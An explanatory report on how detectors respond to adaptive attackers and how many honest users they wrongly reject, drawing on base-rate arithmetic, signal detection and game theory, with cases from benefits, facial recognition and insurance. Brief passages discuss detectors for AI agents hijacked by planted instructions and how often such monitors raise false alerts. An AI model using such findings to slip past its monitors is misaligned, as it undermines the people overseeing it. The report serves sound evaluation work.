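# Do detectors under attack come to reject honest users?

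## What is a wrongful rejection, and why can an accurate detector produce so many?

Banks, benefit agencies, email providers and AI companies must all decide whom or what to let through. A gatekeeper is any such institution or system, including its rules, software and appeals process. The detector is the automated part that scores or flags cases. Most of those screened are honest users, who are entitled to the payment, account or answer they ask for. An AI agent acting as instructed also counts as an honest user. The rest are not entitled to what they ask for, and some of them are adaptive attackers, who change their behaviour in response to the detector.

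A wrongful rejection, or "false positive" in detection research, happens when a detector flags, blocks or penalises an honest user. The opposite error, letting an attacker through, is a miss, or "false negative". The harm from a wrongful rejection ranges from the nuisance of a newsletter lost in a spam folder to a false accusation of benefit fraud, which can ruin a family.

A detector may reject many honest users because attackers forced it to become stricter. To judge that explanation, we need to know how many honest users a detector wrongly rejects when nobody is trying to evade it, a number that can be surprisingly high.

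### From a case to a decision

A detector computes a suspicion score from what the gatekeeper knows about a case, such as an applicant's declared income or the words of an email. The gatekeeper picks a threshold and rejects the cases that score above it. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) applies this rule to AI agents that an outsider may have hijacked with planted instructions. Its detectors score each session and flag it if the score reaches a fixed value. Police facial recognition also uses a threshold. The software compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, and the British Transport Police set the threshold for a match at 0.64 in a trial at London railway stations.

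The scores of honest users and attackers overlap, because an honest applicant with irregular earnings may look like a fraudster and a careful fraudster may look like anybody else. Lowering the threshold therefore catches more attackers but also rejects more honest users, and raising it does the reverse. At the lowest threshold, the gatekeeper rejects everybody, so it misses no attackers but turns away every honest user. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the results for every possible threshold, with the share of attackers caught on one axis and the share of honest users flagged on the other.

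Some researchers use the opposite scale. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), which covers monitors (detectors that screen the requests, outputs or actions of an AI system), a low score means danger, so raising the threshold produces more false alarms. With suspicion scores, lowering the threshold makes a gatekeeper stricter. Other forms of tightening are widening the rules and demanding more proof.

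### One million applicants

Suppose 1,000,000 people apply for a benefit and 1% of them are fraudsters. That 1% is the base rate, the share of attackers among everyone screened. The detector catches 90% of the fraudsters and flags 5% of the honest applicants.

There are 10,000 fraudsters, of whom the detector flags 9,000 and misses 1,000. There are 990,000 honest applicants, and 5% of them is 49,500. The agency now has 58,500 flagged applications, and only 9,000 of them, about 15%, are fraudulent. Yet the detector has classified about 95% of all applicants correctly. (Overall accuracy is a poor guide anyway: a detector that never flagged anyone would be right 99% of the time.)

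If the base rate falls to 0.1% and the detector stays the same, it catches 900 of 1,000 fraudsters and flags 49,950 of 999,000 honest applicants. Fewer than 2% of the applicants it flags are fraudsters, and it wrongly rejects about 55 honest applicants for every fraudster it catches.

The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. If *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of attackers caught and *w* the share of honest users flagged, then

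share of flags that are right = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*w*).

When *b* is small, the honest group is so much larger than the other that even a small *w* can make most rejections wrongful. Ignoring this is called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) is the classic statement of it for computer security. The paper begins with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both the sick and the healthy. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

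Axelsson then imagines a small computer network that logs a million records a day, which he groups into 100,000 events, two of them intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, which still sounds very low, the security officer would get about 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones. Axelsson expected the officer to start ignoring them all. Where a flag automatically stops a payment or blocks an account, nobody has the chance to ignore it, so a false alarm harms an honest user.

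The same arithmetic applies to current AI systems. One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested ranked a random hijacked session above a random clean one about 88% of the time. When 2% of sessions were hijacked, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. A clean session was therefore about a quarter as likely to be flagged as a hijacked one. With the same error rates, about 80% of the detector's flags would be correct in a test set where half the sessions were attacks. Laboratory tests often include a high share of attacks. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. The share of correct flags also varied between about 4% and 12% when only the proportion of harmless sessions that were hard to tell from attacks changed.

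No attacker in that experiment adapted to the detector, and the problem can occur without one. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for language models that verify citations, about 24 of every 25 entries that GPT-5.1 flagged would be false alarms if 2% of citations were bad.

### Moving the threshold or improving the detector

An agency unhappy with 49,500 wrongful rejections could raise its threshold. Suppose this cuts the share of honest applicants flagged from 5% to 1%, and the share of fraudsters caught from 90% to 70%. Wrongful rejections would drop to 9,900, but the number of fraudsters admitted would triple to 3,000.

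A better detector separates honest applicants from fraudsters more cleanly, perhaps because it uses a more reliable record of income. It might flag 1% of honest applicants and still catch 90% of fraudsters. On an ROC plot, changing the threshold moves a detector along its curve, while a better detector has a higher curve. The table adds a base rate of 8%, roughly the share of malicious queries that *PreAct-Bench* (2026) reports for language models in real use.

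| Setting, per 1,000,000 applicants | Attackers caught | Attackers missed | Honest users flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate 1% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| Base rate 0.1%, same detector | 900 | 100 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| Base rate 8%, same detector | 72,000 | 8,000 | 46,000 | 61% |
| Base rate 1%, higher threshold | 7,000 | 3,000 | 9,900 | 41% |
| Base rate 1%, better detector | 9,000 | 1,000 | 9,900 | 48% |

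An operator whose detector is under attack can make it stricter or look for better evidence. Only making it stricter necessarily means rejecting more honest users.

### Three figures that share a name

Public reports tend to give a single "error rate", which may be any of three quantities that can differ by a factor of thousands.

The wrongful-rejection rate is the share of honest users whom the gatekeeper rejects, which is 5% in the starting example. It measures the risk to an honest person, and it is the figure to watch for signs that a gatekeeper has become stricter. It does not measure how likely a flagged user is to be dishonest. Because it is an average, it can also hide the fact that wrongful rejections fall mainly on one group.

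In the same example, 85% of rejections are wrong. An official deciding how to treat a flagged person needs this number, but it is a misleading measure of strictness because it changes with the base rate of fraud. If fraud rises from 1% to 8%, the share of flags that are wrong falls from 85% to 39%, while each honest applicant still faces the same 5% risk of being flagged.

The confusion appears in published figures on facial recognition by London's police. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives the city's main force a "false alert rate" of 0.0003%, or ten people among more than three million faces. SW Londoner, a local news site, reported that the rate of false alerts had fallen from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% by 2025. Those figures make sense only as shares of alerts. The site also reported that 80% of the false alerts in 2025 concerned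 people with a Black background, which an overall rate would not show. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists nine alerts in Croydon on 9 January, one of them false. That is 11% of alerts, but the force recorded a rate of 0.01% because it divided by the estimated 7,720 faces seen.

The railway trial is a starker example. By June 2026 the cameras had scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). That is again a false alert rate of 0.0003% per face, though a rate based on one event is very rough. Yet every alert was wrong, whereas the Metropolitan Police, using the same threshold of 0.64, credited its own deployments with 962 arrests in a year. The most likely reason for the gap is that few people on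 the railway force's narrower watchlist walked past, but the cameras may also have missed some. Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) reported that by late September the cameras had scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests.

The overturn rate is the share of appealed rejections that the gatekeeper or a court reverses. It is the easiest of the three to obtain, but also the easiest to misuse. For example, insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of US public health insurance for older people, often require approval before treatment, and in 2024 they denied 4.1 million such requests in full or in part. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy organisation KFF, found that patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials,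 and that 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. Appeals therefore overturned about 9% of all denials at least in part. Nobody knows how many of the others were wrong, so the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 9%, if every denial without an appeal was correct, to 98%, if every one was a mistake.

Even the 9% is open to question. KFF points out that an insurer may reverse a denial because the first request lacked documents. People who appeal may also have stronger cases than people who don't. A high overturn rate is therefore good evidence that a gatekeeper makes correctable mistakes, but it isn't a reliable way to estimate how many.

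In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), plaintiffs suing the insurer UnitedHealth allege that the company ended elderly patients' care on the basis of an AI model with a "90% error rate". They base that rate on their claim that over 90% of denials are reversed on appeal. But they also say that only roughly 0.2% of policyholders appeal, a number they took from a study of a different insurance market. Together, their figures would document reversals for about two denials in every thousand. The model may be as bad as they allege, but this evidence can't establish it. The case was still in litigation in August 2026, when they filed their *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

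### When the attacker responds

So far we have assumed that attackers don't adapt. Spam filtering was an early field in which researchers modelled attackers who do. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The adversary may disguise malicious emails, with a penalty for each change, but cannot alter innocent ones. The classifier then chooses its best response.

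The starting filter was naive Bayes, a standard method that adds up the evidence from each word for and against an email being spam. It was tested on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. Before any adaptation, it missed 94 spam messages and blocked two legitimate ones. A simulated spammer then chose up to 20 innocent-looking words to add to each message to bring its score under the threshold, and all 481 spam messages got through. The filter still blocked two legitimate messages, because neither the filter nor the legitimate mail had changed.

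An attacker's adaptation hurts honest users only if the gatekeeper responds in a way that rejects them, and in this experiment it did not. Dalvi and colleagues built a second filter that accounted for the spammer's best strategy. It missed 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate mail. Their explanation is that a spammer who knows the filter rarely sends an undisguised message, so an email that looks mildly like spam and carries no disguise is more likely to be legitimate.

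The result is encouraging but fragile. Only two of 2,412 legitimate messages had been blocked, which left almost no room for improvement, and the second filter knew the spammer's costs and methods, which real gatekeepers have to guess. When the spammer could substitute synonyms instead of adding words, the informed filter missed 164 spam messages and blocked one legitimate message. In a repeated version of the word-adding game, the filter's performance kept rising and falling from round to round without settling. This experiment only begins to explore the conditions that determine whether the best threshold rises or falls against an adapting attacker.

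### The claim and its rivals

This report tests the claim that attackers' adaptation drives gatekeepers to reject more honest users. For this to be true, attackers must have changed their behaviour in response to the detector, the gatekeeper must have become stricter because of that, and the wrongful-rejection rate must have risen as a result. A large number of wrongful rejections does not prove any of this, since the detector in the worked example produces 49,500 of them even when attackers do not adapt.

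One rival explanation is institutional pressure. A gatekeeper may become stricter to save money or satisfy politicians, regardless of what attackers do. The UnitedHealth plaintiffs allege this kind of pressure in a case that involves no attacker. They say managers told staff to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the length the model projected, and disciplined those who deviated.

Bad inference is the other rival explanation for wrongful rejections. An agency may treat a mismatch between two databases as proof of a lie when the cause is a late form, or read "95% accurate" as a 95% chance that a flagged person is guilty. Such mistakes harm honest people from the first day a detector is used, even if nobody is committing fraud.

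Real cases are hard to sort because the explanations can overlap. A genuine fraud may give politicians a reason to demand savings, and an agency in a hurry may then adopt a rule based on a faulty inference. In such a case, the order of events matters, as does whether the new rule targeted anything the fraudsters had done.

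## When does an attacker who adapts make a detector stricter?

Attackers who adapt become harder to tell from honest users. A gatekeeper may respond by lowering its threshold, leaving it alone, or even raising it. A simple model from signal detection theory, the study of how to make decisions from noisy evidence, shows when each response makes sense.

### The model

Suppose that honest users' suspicion scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that attackers' scores follow the same distribution but with mean *d*. The larger *d* is, the better the detector separates the two groups. A random attacker scores higher than a random honest user 98% of the time at *d* = 3, 92% at *d* = 2, 76% at *d* = 1, and 50% at *d* = 0, which is no better than chance. The detector of hijacked AI agents that Abbasi and colleagues tested ranked sessions correctly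 about 88% of the time, so its *d* would be about 1.7 if its scores were normal.

Mimicry lowers *d* by moving the attacker's score closer to the average for honest users, as when a fraudster claims an ordinary income or a spammer pads a message with harmless words. Honest users' scores don't change.

The gatekeeper rejects everyone who scores above a threshold *t*. Let *p* be the base rate, *M* the cost of a miss and *R* the cost of a wrongful rejection. The average cost per case is then

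*pM* Φ(*t* − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*R* [1 − Φ(*t*)],

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. The first term counts attackers who score below the threshold and get in, and the second counts honest users who score above it.

To find the cheapest threshold, imagine lowering it by a tiny amount. The gatekeeper now catches the attackers whose scores lie right at the threshold, but it also rejects the honest users who score the same. Lowering the threshold pays for as long as those attackers would have cost more than those rejections do. It stops paying where the height of the attackers' curve, divided by the height of the honest curve, equals (1 − *p*)*R*/(*pM*). For these two curves the ratio of heights at *t* is *e* raised to the power *dt* − *d*²/2. Taking logarithms and solving for *t* gives

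*t* = *d*/2 + ln[(1 − *p*)*R*/(*pM*)]/*d*.

The first term is the midpoint between the two averages. The second lowers the threshold from there if attackers are common or misses are very harmful, and raises it if attackers are rare or wrongful rejections are very harmful. Because *d* is in the denominator, this shift grows as the evidence gets worse. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, give the same formula, measured from the midpoint, and conclude that the better an observer can tell two signals apart, the less the payoffs should bias the choice between them.

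### A gatekeeper that minimises cost

Suppose 1% of users are attackers and a gatekeeper considers one miss as bad as 1,000 wrongful rejections, as an airport might when it screens for bombs. At *d* = 3, it does best to reject 23% of honest users. If mimicry cuts *d* to 2, that figure rises to 56%, and at *d* = 1 it reaches 96.5%. Among a million people screened, wrongful rejections rise from about 231,000 at *d* = 3 to 955,000 at *d* = 1. The share of attackers caught hardly changes and stays above 98%, so honest users bear almost all the loss of accuracy.

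If a miss is only 10 times as bad as a wrongful rejection, as it might be for a shop that screens small refunds, attackers who adapt far enough make the detector more lenient instead. The wrongful-rejection rate rises from 1.2% at *d* = 3 to 1.6% at *d* = 2, then falls to 0.3% at *d* = 1. At *d* = 1 the detector catches fewer than 4% of attackers, down from 77%, and the gatekeeper's total losses are only about 1% lower than if it admitted everybody. Whoever bears the losses from misses is much worse off, but honest users are less likely to be rejected than before the attackers adapted.

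By the formula, further mimicry makes a loss-minimising gatekeeper stricter as long as its detector still catches more than half of attackers, and more lenient once it catches less than half. The threshold stops falling when it reaches *d*, the attackers' average score. When a miss is 10 times as bad as a wrongful rejection, this reversal happens at a *d* of about 2.1, and the wrongful-rejection rate never exceeds 1.6%. When a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the best threshold always catches more than half of attackers, so further mimicry always makes the gatekeeper stricter.

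With no detector, a gatekeeper would have to admit everybody or reject everybody. Rejecting everybody does less expected harm if *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*R*. At a base rate of 1%, this requires a miss to be more than 99 times as bad as a wrongful rejection. The threshold rises to 999 at a base rate of 0.1% and falls to 11.5 at 8%. As *d* shrinks towards zero, the gatekeeper ends up close to the choice it would have made without a detector. Two gatekeepers that consider a miss equally bad may therefore respond to the same mimicry in opposite ways if their base rates differ.

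Few institutions write down how much worse they consider one error than the other, but a threshold implies a ratio. The benefit agency in the earlier worked example catches 90% of fraudsters and flags 5% of honest applicants. If its scores are normal and its threshold minimizes the total harm from errors, it is treating a miss as about 58 times as bad as a wrongful rejection. That is below 99, so enough mimicry would eventually make this agency give up on detection too. Before that, its wrongful-rejection rate would triple, to about 15% at a *d* of roughly 1. An agency that seems to care moderately about both errors could therefore turn away many honest people before leniency became the better choice.

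People don't always move their thresholds by the full amount the formula gives. Locke and Robinson reanalysed an experiment in which listeners earned four times as much for recognising a high tone as for a low one. The most profitable threshold was 0.4 below the midpoint. Listeners without symptoms of anxiety or low mood set theirs only 0.13 below it on average, and those with symptoms set theirs slightly above it. Healthy observers commonly show such caution. Results from laboratory listeners are weak evidence about institutions, but a gatekeeper with the same habit would tighten less than the formula implies and give up more slowly.

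### A gatekeeper that must catch a fixed share of attackers

A regulator or minister may insist that a detector catch, say, 95% of attackers, without weighing the two errors against each other. The threshold then has to be *d* − 1.64, because 5% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.64 standard deviations below its mean. As attackers move closer to the honest average, the threshold falls by the same distance.

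Under this rule the wrongful-rejection rate is 9% at *d* = 3, 36% at *d* = 2 and 74% at *d* = 1. The gatekeeper keeps tightening as *d* falls and never starts to loosen, because the rule doesn't take into account the harm of wrongful rejections. The rule doesn't depend on the base rate of attackers either. If nine in ten attackers went away, the gatekeeper would still reject the same share of honest users to catch 95% of the attackers who remained.

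### A gatekeeper that caps wrongful rejections

The reverse rule is to reject no more than a fixed share of honest users, say 1%, and to catch as many attackers as that allows. The threshold then stays at 2.33 whatever the attackers do, so the risk to an honest user doesn't change. The detector catches 75% of attackers at *d* = 3, 37% at *d* = 2 and 9% at *d* = 1.

| Rule, at a base rate of 1% | Honest users rejected at *d* = 3, 2, 1 | Attackers caught at *d* = 3, 2, 1 |
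|---|---|---|
| Minimise cost, a miss 1,000 times as bad | 23%, 56%, 96.5% | 98.8%, 98.4%, 99.8% |
| Minimise cost, a miss 10 times as bad | 1.2%, 1.6%, 0.3% | 77%, 44%, 4% |
| Always catch 95% of attackers | 9%, 36%, 74% | 95%, 95%, 95% |
| Never reject more than 1% of honest users | 1%, 1%, 1% | 75%, 37%, 9% |

Statisticians call the capped rule a Neyman-Pearson test, after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who worked out its theory in 1933. In *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion*, Hu, Chen and Zhu (2022) turned it into a game in which an attacker intercepts a user's messages and alters them before they reach the detector. He wants abnormal messages to pass, but his penalty grows with the difference between the altered messages and the originals.

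Against a naive detector, which assumes that no message has been altered, the attacker leaves normal users' messages alone and shifts abnormal ones out of the region that the detector rejects. How far he goes depends on λ, which sets the penalty for distortion. Suppose the detector would catch 75% of abnormal users without interference. By the formula of Hu and colleagues, it catches 52% when λ is 1, 29% when λ is 0.5 and 5% when λ is 0.25. With no penalty, it catches none. Its false alarm rate stays at the cap for every λ, as in the simple model.

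A detector that expects the distortion does better than the naive one, though worse than it would with no attacker. In this version of the game, the attacker also distorts normal users' messages, so the detector has to become more conservative to avoid raising more false alarms. The cap also applies to a different quantity. The detector flags a message only if the probability that its sender is normal, given the message, is below the cap. This limits the share of flags that are wrong, which is much stricter than limiting the share of honest users flagged. With a cap of 1%, a base rate of 1% and free distortion, the detector flags nobody.

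A detector can therefore become either stricter or more lenient when attackers mimic honest users. The direction depends on which error the gatekeeper holds fixed. If the gatekeeper weighs both errors, it depends on which one they give more weight after accounting for the base rate.

A change of rule can therefore matter more than a change in the attackers. At *d* = 2, switching from a 1% cap to a 95% catch requirement raises a gatekeeper's wrongful-rejection rate from 1% to 36%, even if the attackers do nothing new. Mimicry could provoke such a switch. When *d* falls from 3 to 2 under the cap, the number of attackers who get through rises from about 2,500 to 6,300 in every 10,000, and a politician who sees the losses may demand a higher catch rate. The attackers' adaptation and the politician's decision would then both be causes of the wrongful rejections that follow.

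### Attackers weigh costs too

So far *d* has fallen as if mimicry had no downside for the attacker. In practice, a fraudster who claims less attracts less suspicion but also earns less. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) models this trade-off as a game. The attacker chooses how aggressively to attack, gains a reward for the attack and incurs a fixed penalty if the defender detects him. The defender loses what the attacker gains and incurs a penalty for each false alarm. Normal users behave at random, following a probability distribution that both sides know.

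In most versions of this game, no single threshold is stable. If the defender always used the same one, the attacker would stay just below it. The defender would then want to lower it, starting an endless cycle like the one Dalvi and colleagues saw with spam. Dritsoula and colleagues looked for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own. They found that the defender should pick a threshold at random from a range, with probabilities that leave the attacker indifferent between several levels of aggression.

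The attacker copies only the normal behaviour that benefits him most. In one example, a normal user visits a valuable server about 20 times in 100 opportunities, and one user in five is an attacker. By the paper's formulas, attackers imitate roughly the busiest fifth of normal users. The defender has no reason to flag behaviour that attackers never copy, so about four in five normal users are at no risk. The wrongful rejections all fall on the busiest users, and chance decides which of them are flagged, even among those with identical records. A normal user with 30 visits would be flagged about 6% of the time.

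When the penalty for a false alarm was higher, the defender shifted towards higher thresholds and raised fewer false alarms against honest users. It did so even though attackers then attacked more aggressively and gained more. This agrees with the simple model, where a higher *R* raises the best threshold.

Attackers in the game can also become bolder instead of hiding, as the reward for an attack grows relative to what they lose if detected. In the extreme case they attack at full strength every time and accept that the defender will catch them. The paper's example is click fraud, where a website owner may go for the most expensive advertising keywords and take the money before the advertising network reacts. Such attackers are easy to recognise, so in the simple model their *d* goes up. If the detector catches them too late, lowering its threshold won't solve the problem.

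The results depend on the assumption that an attacker keeps his reward even if he is detected. The paper describes this as reasonable for malicious apps and fake news, which do damage before anyone removes them, but not for spam, which earns nothing if a filter blocks it. For benefit payments, the assumption fits better when an agency pays before finishing its checks than when it pays afterwards.

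### Deterrence and displacement

A strict rule may deter some attackers, which lowers the base rate *p* in the formula and allows a higher threshold. Suppose a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful rejection, *d* is 2, and deterrence cuts the base rate from 1% to 0.1%. The wrongful-rejection rate at the best threshold then falls from 56% to 16%. Honest users would benefit from the earlier strictness, provided the attackers stayed away.

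If strictness kept attackers out, relaxing will attract them back, so the gatekeeper has a reason to stay stricter than the current base rate seems to justify. Clumsy attackers may also give up first. The gatekeeper would then face fewer attackers but better mimics, meaning a lower *p* and a lower *d*, which can push the threshold in opposite directions.

Attackers may also move to an easier target, which lowers the base rate at the gatekeeper they leave and raises it at the one they move to. Suppose a miss is only 10 times as bad as a wrongful rejection for a gatekeeper, and *d* is 2. If newcomers raise its base rate from 1% to 8%, its optimal wrongful-rejection rate rises from 1.6% to 14%. At the original base rate, no amount of mimicry could have pushed that rate above 1.6%. An influx of attackers who use no new disguise can therefore harm honest users more than a few who disguise themselves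 well. The effect disappears if the gatekeeper follows a fixed catch rate or a cap, because neither rule depends on the base rate.

An earlier game supports the link between the number of attackers and strictness. *A Game-Theoretical Approach for Finding Optimal Strategies in an Intruder Classification Game* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2012) models a defender who must tell spies, who adapt, from spammers, who don't. The strictest threshold classifies every intruder as a spy, regardless of behaviour, and the defender uses it more often as spies become more common. In an example where 80% of intruders are spies, the defender uses that threshold only 30% of the time and otherwise chooses with equal probability among all the higher thresholds, including some that hardly ever catch anyone.

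Both games treat the share of attackers as fixed, so they can't be used to predict how many attackers a strict rule would cause to quit and how many would move elsewhere. Those are empirical questions. Deterrence enters the games only through what an attacker loses when detected, which makes the attacker more careful. The games also leave out honest users who change their behaviour, for instance by paying to prove that they are honest.

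### More evidence about each case

A gatekeeper can also try to undo the mimicry by raising *d* again, for example by observing each user for longer. If a detector averages *n* independent scores for the same person, random variation shrinks and the effective *d* grows by a factor of √*n*. Nine scores with a *d* of 1 are therefore as informative as one score with a *d* of 3. For a gatekeeper that must catch 95% of attackers, using nine scores instead of one would cut the wrongful-rejection rate from 74% to 9%.

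Yasodharan and Loiseau (2019), in *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games*, proved a more general result for attackers who choose among disguises that take different amounts of effort. They analysed a defender that minimises a weighted sum of missed attacks and false alarms, and one that caps false alarms. In equilibrium, the errors shrink exponentially as the defender sees more data about each user, at the same rate as if every attacker used the disguise that takes the least effort. This suggests that with enough data, putting more effort into a disguise gains the attacker little.

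The result requires that no disguise match honest behaviour exactly, and that the available disguises stay far enough from honest behaviour compared with the one that is easiest for the attacker to adopt. It also assumes that observations are independent draws from the same pattern. A fraudster who behaves honestly for months and then steals everything in one day would violate that assumption.

A defender can also raise *d* by measuring something new. Dritsoula and colleagues simulated a defender that already counted visits to a valuable server and then began to record how many of a user's connection attempts failed. Frequent failures are typical of someone probing a network for weaknesses. The defender gained while attackers were unaware of the second measure. Once they knew about it and adjusted, the defender lost most of that gain but still did better than with one measure. Better evidence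 can therefore ease the pressure to reject honest users, though it helps most before attackers learn what is being measured.

### Cuckoos, cowbirds and their hosts

Birds face a version of this problem when cuckoos and cowbirds lay eggs in their nests, and many hosts throw out eggs that look wrong. *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism*, a study of a common cuckoo host, explains that a bird that is too strict may eject its own eggs, while one that is too lax will accept any cuckoo egg. In *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry*, Xu, Servedio and colleagues (2023) modelled how cowbirds and a host species evolve together when a host that has ejected one egg becomes quicker to eject the next. The more nests the cowbirds used, the less difference between eggs the hosts tolerated. Where parasitism was heavy and learning strong, the two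 kinds of egg became so hard to tell apart that hosts were likely to eject their own more often. At very high levels of learning, evolution partly reversed and hosts became more tolerant again, much as a gatekeeper that minimises its losses eventually relaxes. The same team also tested American robins. Those that had first found a model cowbird egg in the nest later rejected 18 of 23 deep blue model eggs, compared with 9 of 20 among robins that had first found an imitation of their own egg. Exposure to a parasite's egg made the robins stricter towards odd eggs, but every egg in the test was foreign, so the experiment did not measure how often a stricter robin ejects its own.

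## What does a stricter gatekeeper cost honest people who are still accepted?

In the models so far, only attackers adapt, but in practice honest applicants often do too. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) points out that even creditworthy Americans routinely open lines of credit just to raise their credit scores. A stricter rule can therefore harm honest people without rejecting them, by making them do more to be accepted.

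### A published rule and the people who respond to it

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model it as a game between Jury and Contestant. Jury, the gatekeeper, publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant, who stands for the people being judged, sees the rule and may change their features, at a cost that both players know. Jury wants to accept the people who were qualified before they changed anything, so she predicts how people will respond before choosing the rule.

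Hardt and colleagues use school admissions as an example. The number of books in a household predicts how well a child will do at school, but if a school used that number, parents could buy books that nobody reads. A school that knows how many books a family would buy to win a place can raise the requirement by that many. Families who met the old standard can still reach the new one, but the others cannot afford to. For a broad class of costs that includes this example, Hardt and colleagues proved that Jury, the player who sets the rule, can get as close as she likes to the best achievable accuracy. They thought keeping the rule secret was a poor substitute, since rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from past decisions.

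In this field, a "positive" is a qualified person or a favourable decision, whereas in fraud detection it is a flag. A "false negative" here is the wrongful rejection of a qualified person, and a "false positive" is the wrongful acceptance of an unqualified one. Scores measure how qualified someone looks rather than how suspicious, so a gatekeeper becomes stricter by raising the cut-off.

### Why greater accuracy raises the burden

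Raising the requirement works well for the school, but a family that already qualified now has to buy books too. Milli and colleagues call this kind of cost the social burden. They define it as the least a qualified person would have to spend to be accepted, averaged over all qualified people. That amount is zero for anyone already above the cut-off.

In the model, a person's features determine the chance that they are qualified. Looking more qualified takes money or effort, and larger changes take more. Looking less qualified takes neither. Gaming changes only how qualified a person looks. If nobody games, the most accurate rule is to accept everyone whose chance is at least 0.5, because accepting such a person is right at least as often as it is wrong. The theorem is that if people do game, any rule more accurate than this 0.5 cut-off also imposes a higher social burden.

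The first step of the proof is to show that every rule is equivalent to a cut-off. People who game a rule choose the accepted features that are easiest to attain. Those features imply the lowest chance of being qualified that the rule accepts, so the rule's effect depends only on that chance.

When people can game their scores, a cut-off of 0.5 admits everyone at 0.5 or above, plus some people below 0.5 who raise their scores to reach it. A lower cut-off would admit even more people who are probably unqualified, so any more accurate rule must have a higher cut-off. But a higher cut-off raises the cost of acceptance for everyone below it, including some qualified people, so the average cost to qualified people goes up.

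Suppose the cost of raising an applicant's apparent chance is proportional to the increase, and an increase of 0.3 costs as much as the benefit is worth. The most accurate cut-off is then 0.8, which an applicant at 0.5 can just reach. The gatekeeper accepts the same people it would have accepted with a cut-off of 0.5 if nobody gamed. But an applicant at 0.6, who would have passed a cut-off of 0.5 at no cost, now has to raise their apparent chance by 0.2, which costs two thirds of the benefit's value, and an applicant at 0.5 has to spend all of it.

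Suppose also that applicants' chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A cut-off of 0.5 gives the right decision for 75% of applicants if nobody games the system, but only 66% if everybody does. Raising the cut-off to 0.8 restores the 75%, but it also increases the social burden from 14% of the benefit's value to 57%.

### When a burden becomes a rejection

The theorem is about burden and does not imply that the gatekeeper rejects more honest people. In the example, the gatekeeper rejects 25% of qualified people at a cut-off of 0.8, the same share as at 0.5 without gaming. But this holds only if honest people can raise their scores enough and do so. An applicant at 0.6 who can add only 0.15 reaches 0.75, and the gatekeeper rejects them. The same happens to applicants who don't know the rule, or who think that honest people shouldn't have to dress up their applications.

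| Cut-off and behaviour | Qualified people rejected | Unqualified people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, nobody games | 25% | 25% |
| 0.5, everybody games | 4% | 64% |
| 0.8, everybody games | 25% | 25% |
| 0.8, qualified people can afford only half as large a rise | 42% | 25% |
| 0.8, only unqualified people game | 64% | 25% |

The last two rows show what happens when a gatekeeper chooses 0.8, wrongly expecting honest people to game as much as everyone else. This mistake is plausible in fraud control because a professional fraudster may study the rules more closely than someone who applies once. Some honest people can pass an identity check, such as the one California imposed on unemployment claimants, with little effort, but others can't pass it at all.

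Milli and colleagues doubted that people respond as precisely as the model assumes, so they defined the burden as the cost of gaining acceptance, whether or not a person incurs it. The measure can also reveal harm that doesn't show up in rejection rates. Qualified members of two groups may be accepted at the same rate and still face quite different burdens, according to *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025).

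### Who bears the burden

Milli and colleagues illustrated such differences with 301,536 American FICO credit scores. Lenders typically required a score of 58, on a scale from 0 to 100, for a loan at the best rates. The researchers counted borrowers as qualified if they did not fall 90 days behind on any debt over the next 18 to 24 months. Qualified Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than qualified white borrowers, so more of them would have to improve their scores to pass any given cut-off.

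The researchers then assumed that each extra point costs a borrower a fixed amount. As they raised the cut-off, the burden on creditworthy Black borrowers rose faster than the burden on creditworthy white borrowers. The gap grew faster still when they assumed that a point costs Black borrowers more, for instance because lower wages make it harder to pay down debt. The study used real scores but assumed the costs, so it is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. It also doesn't show that lenders had raised their cut-offs in response to gaming.

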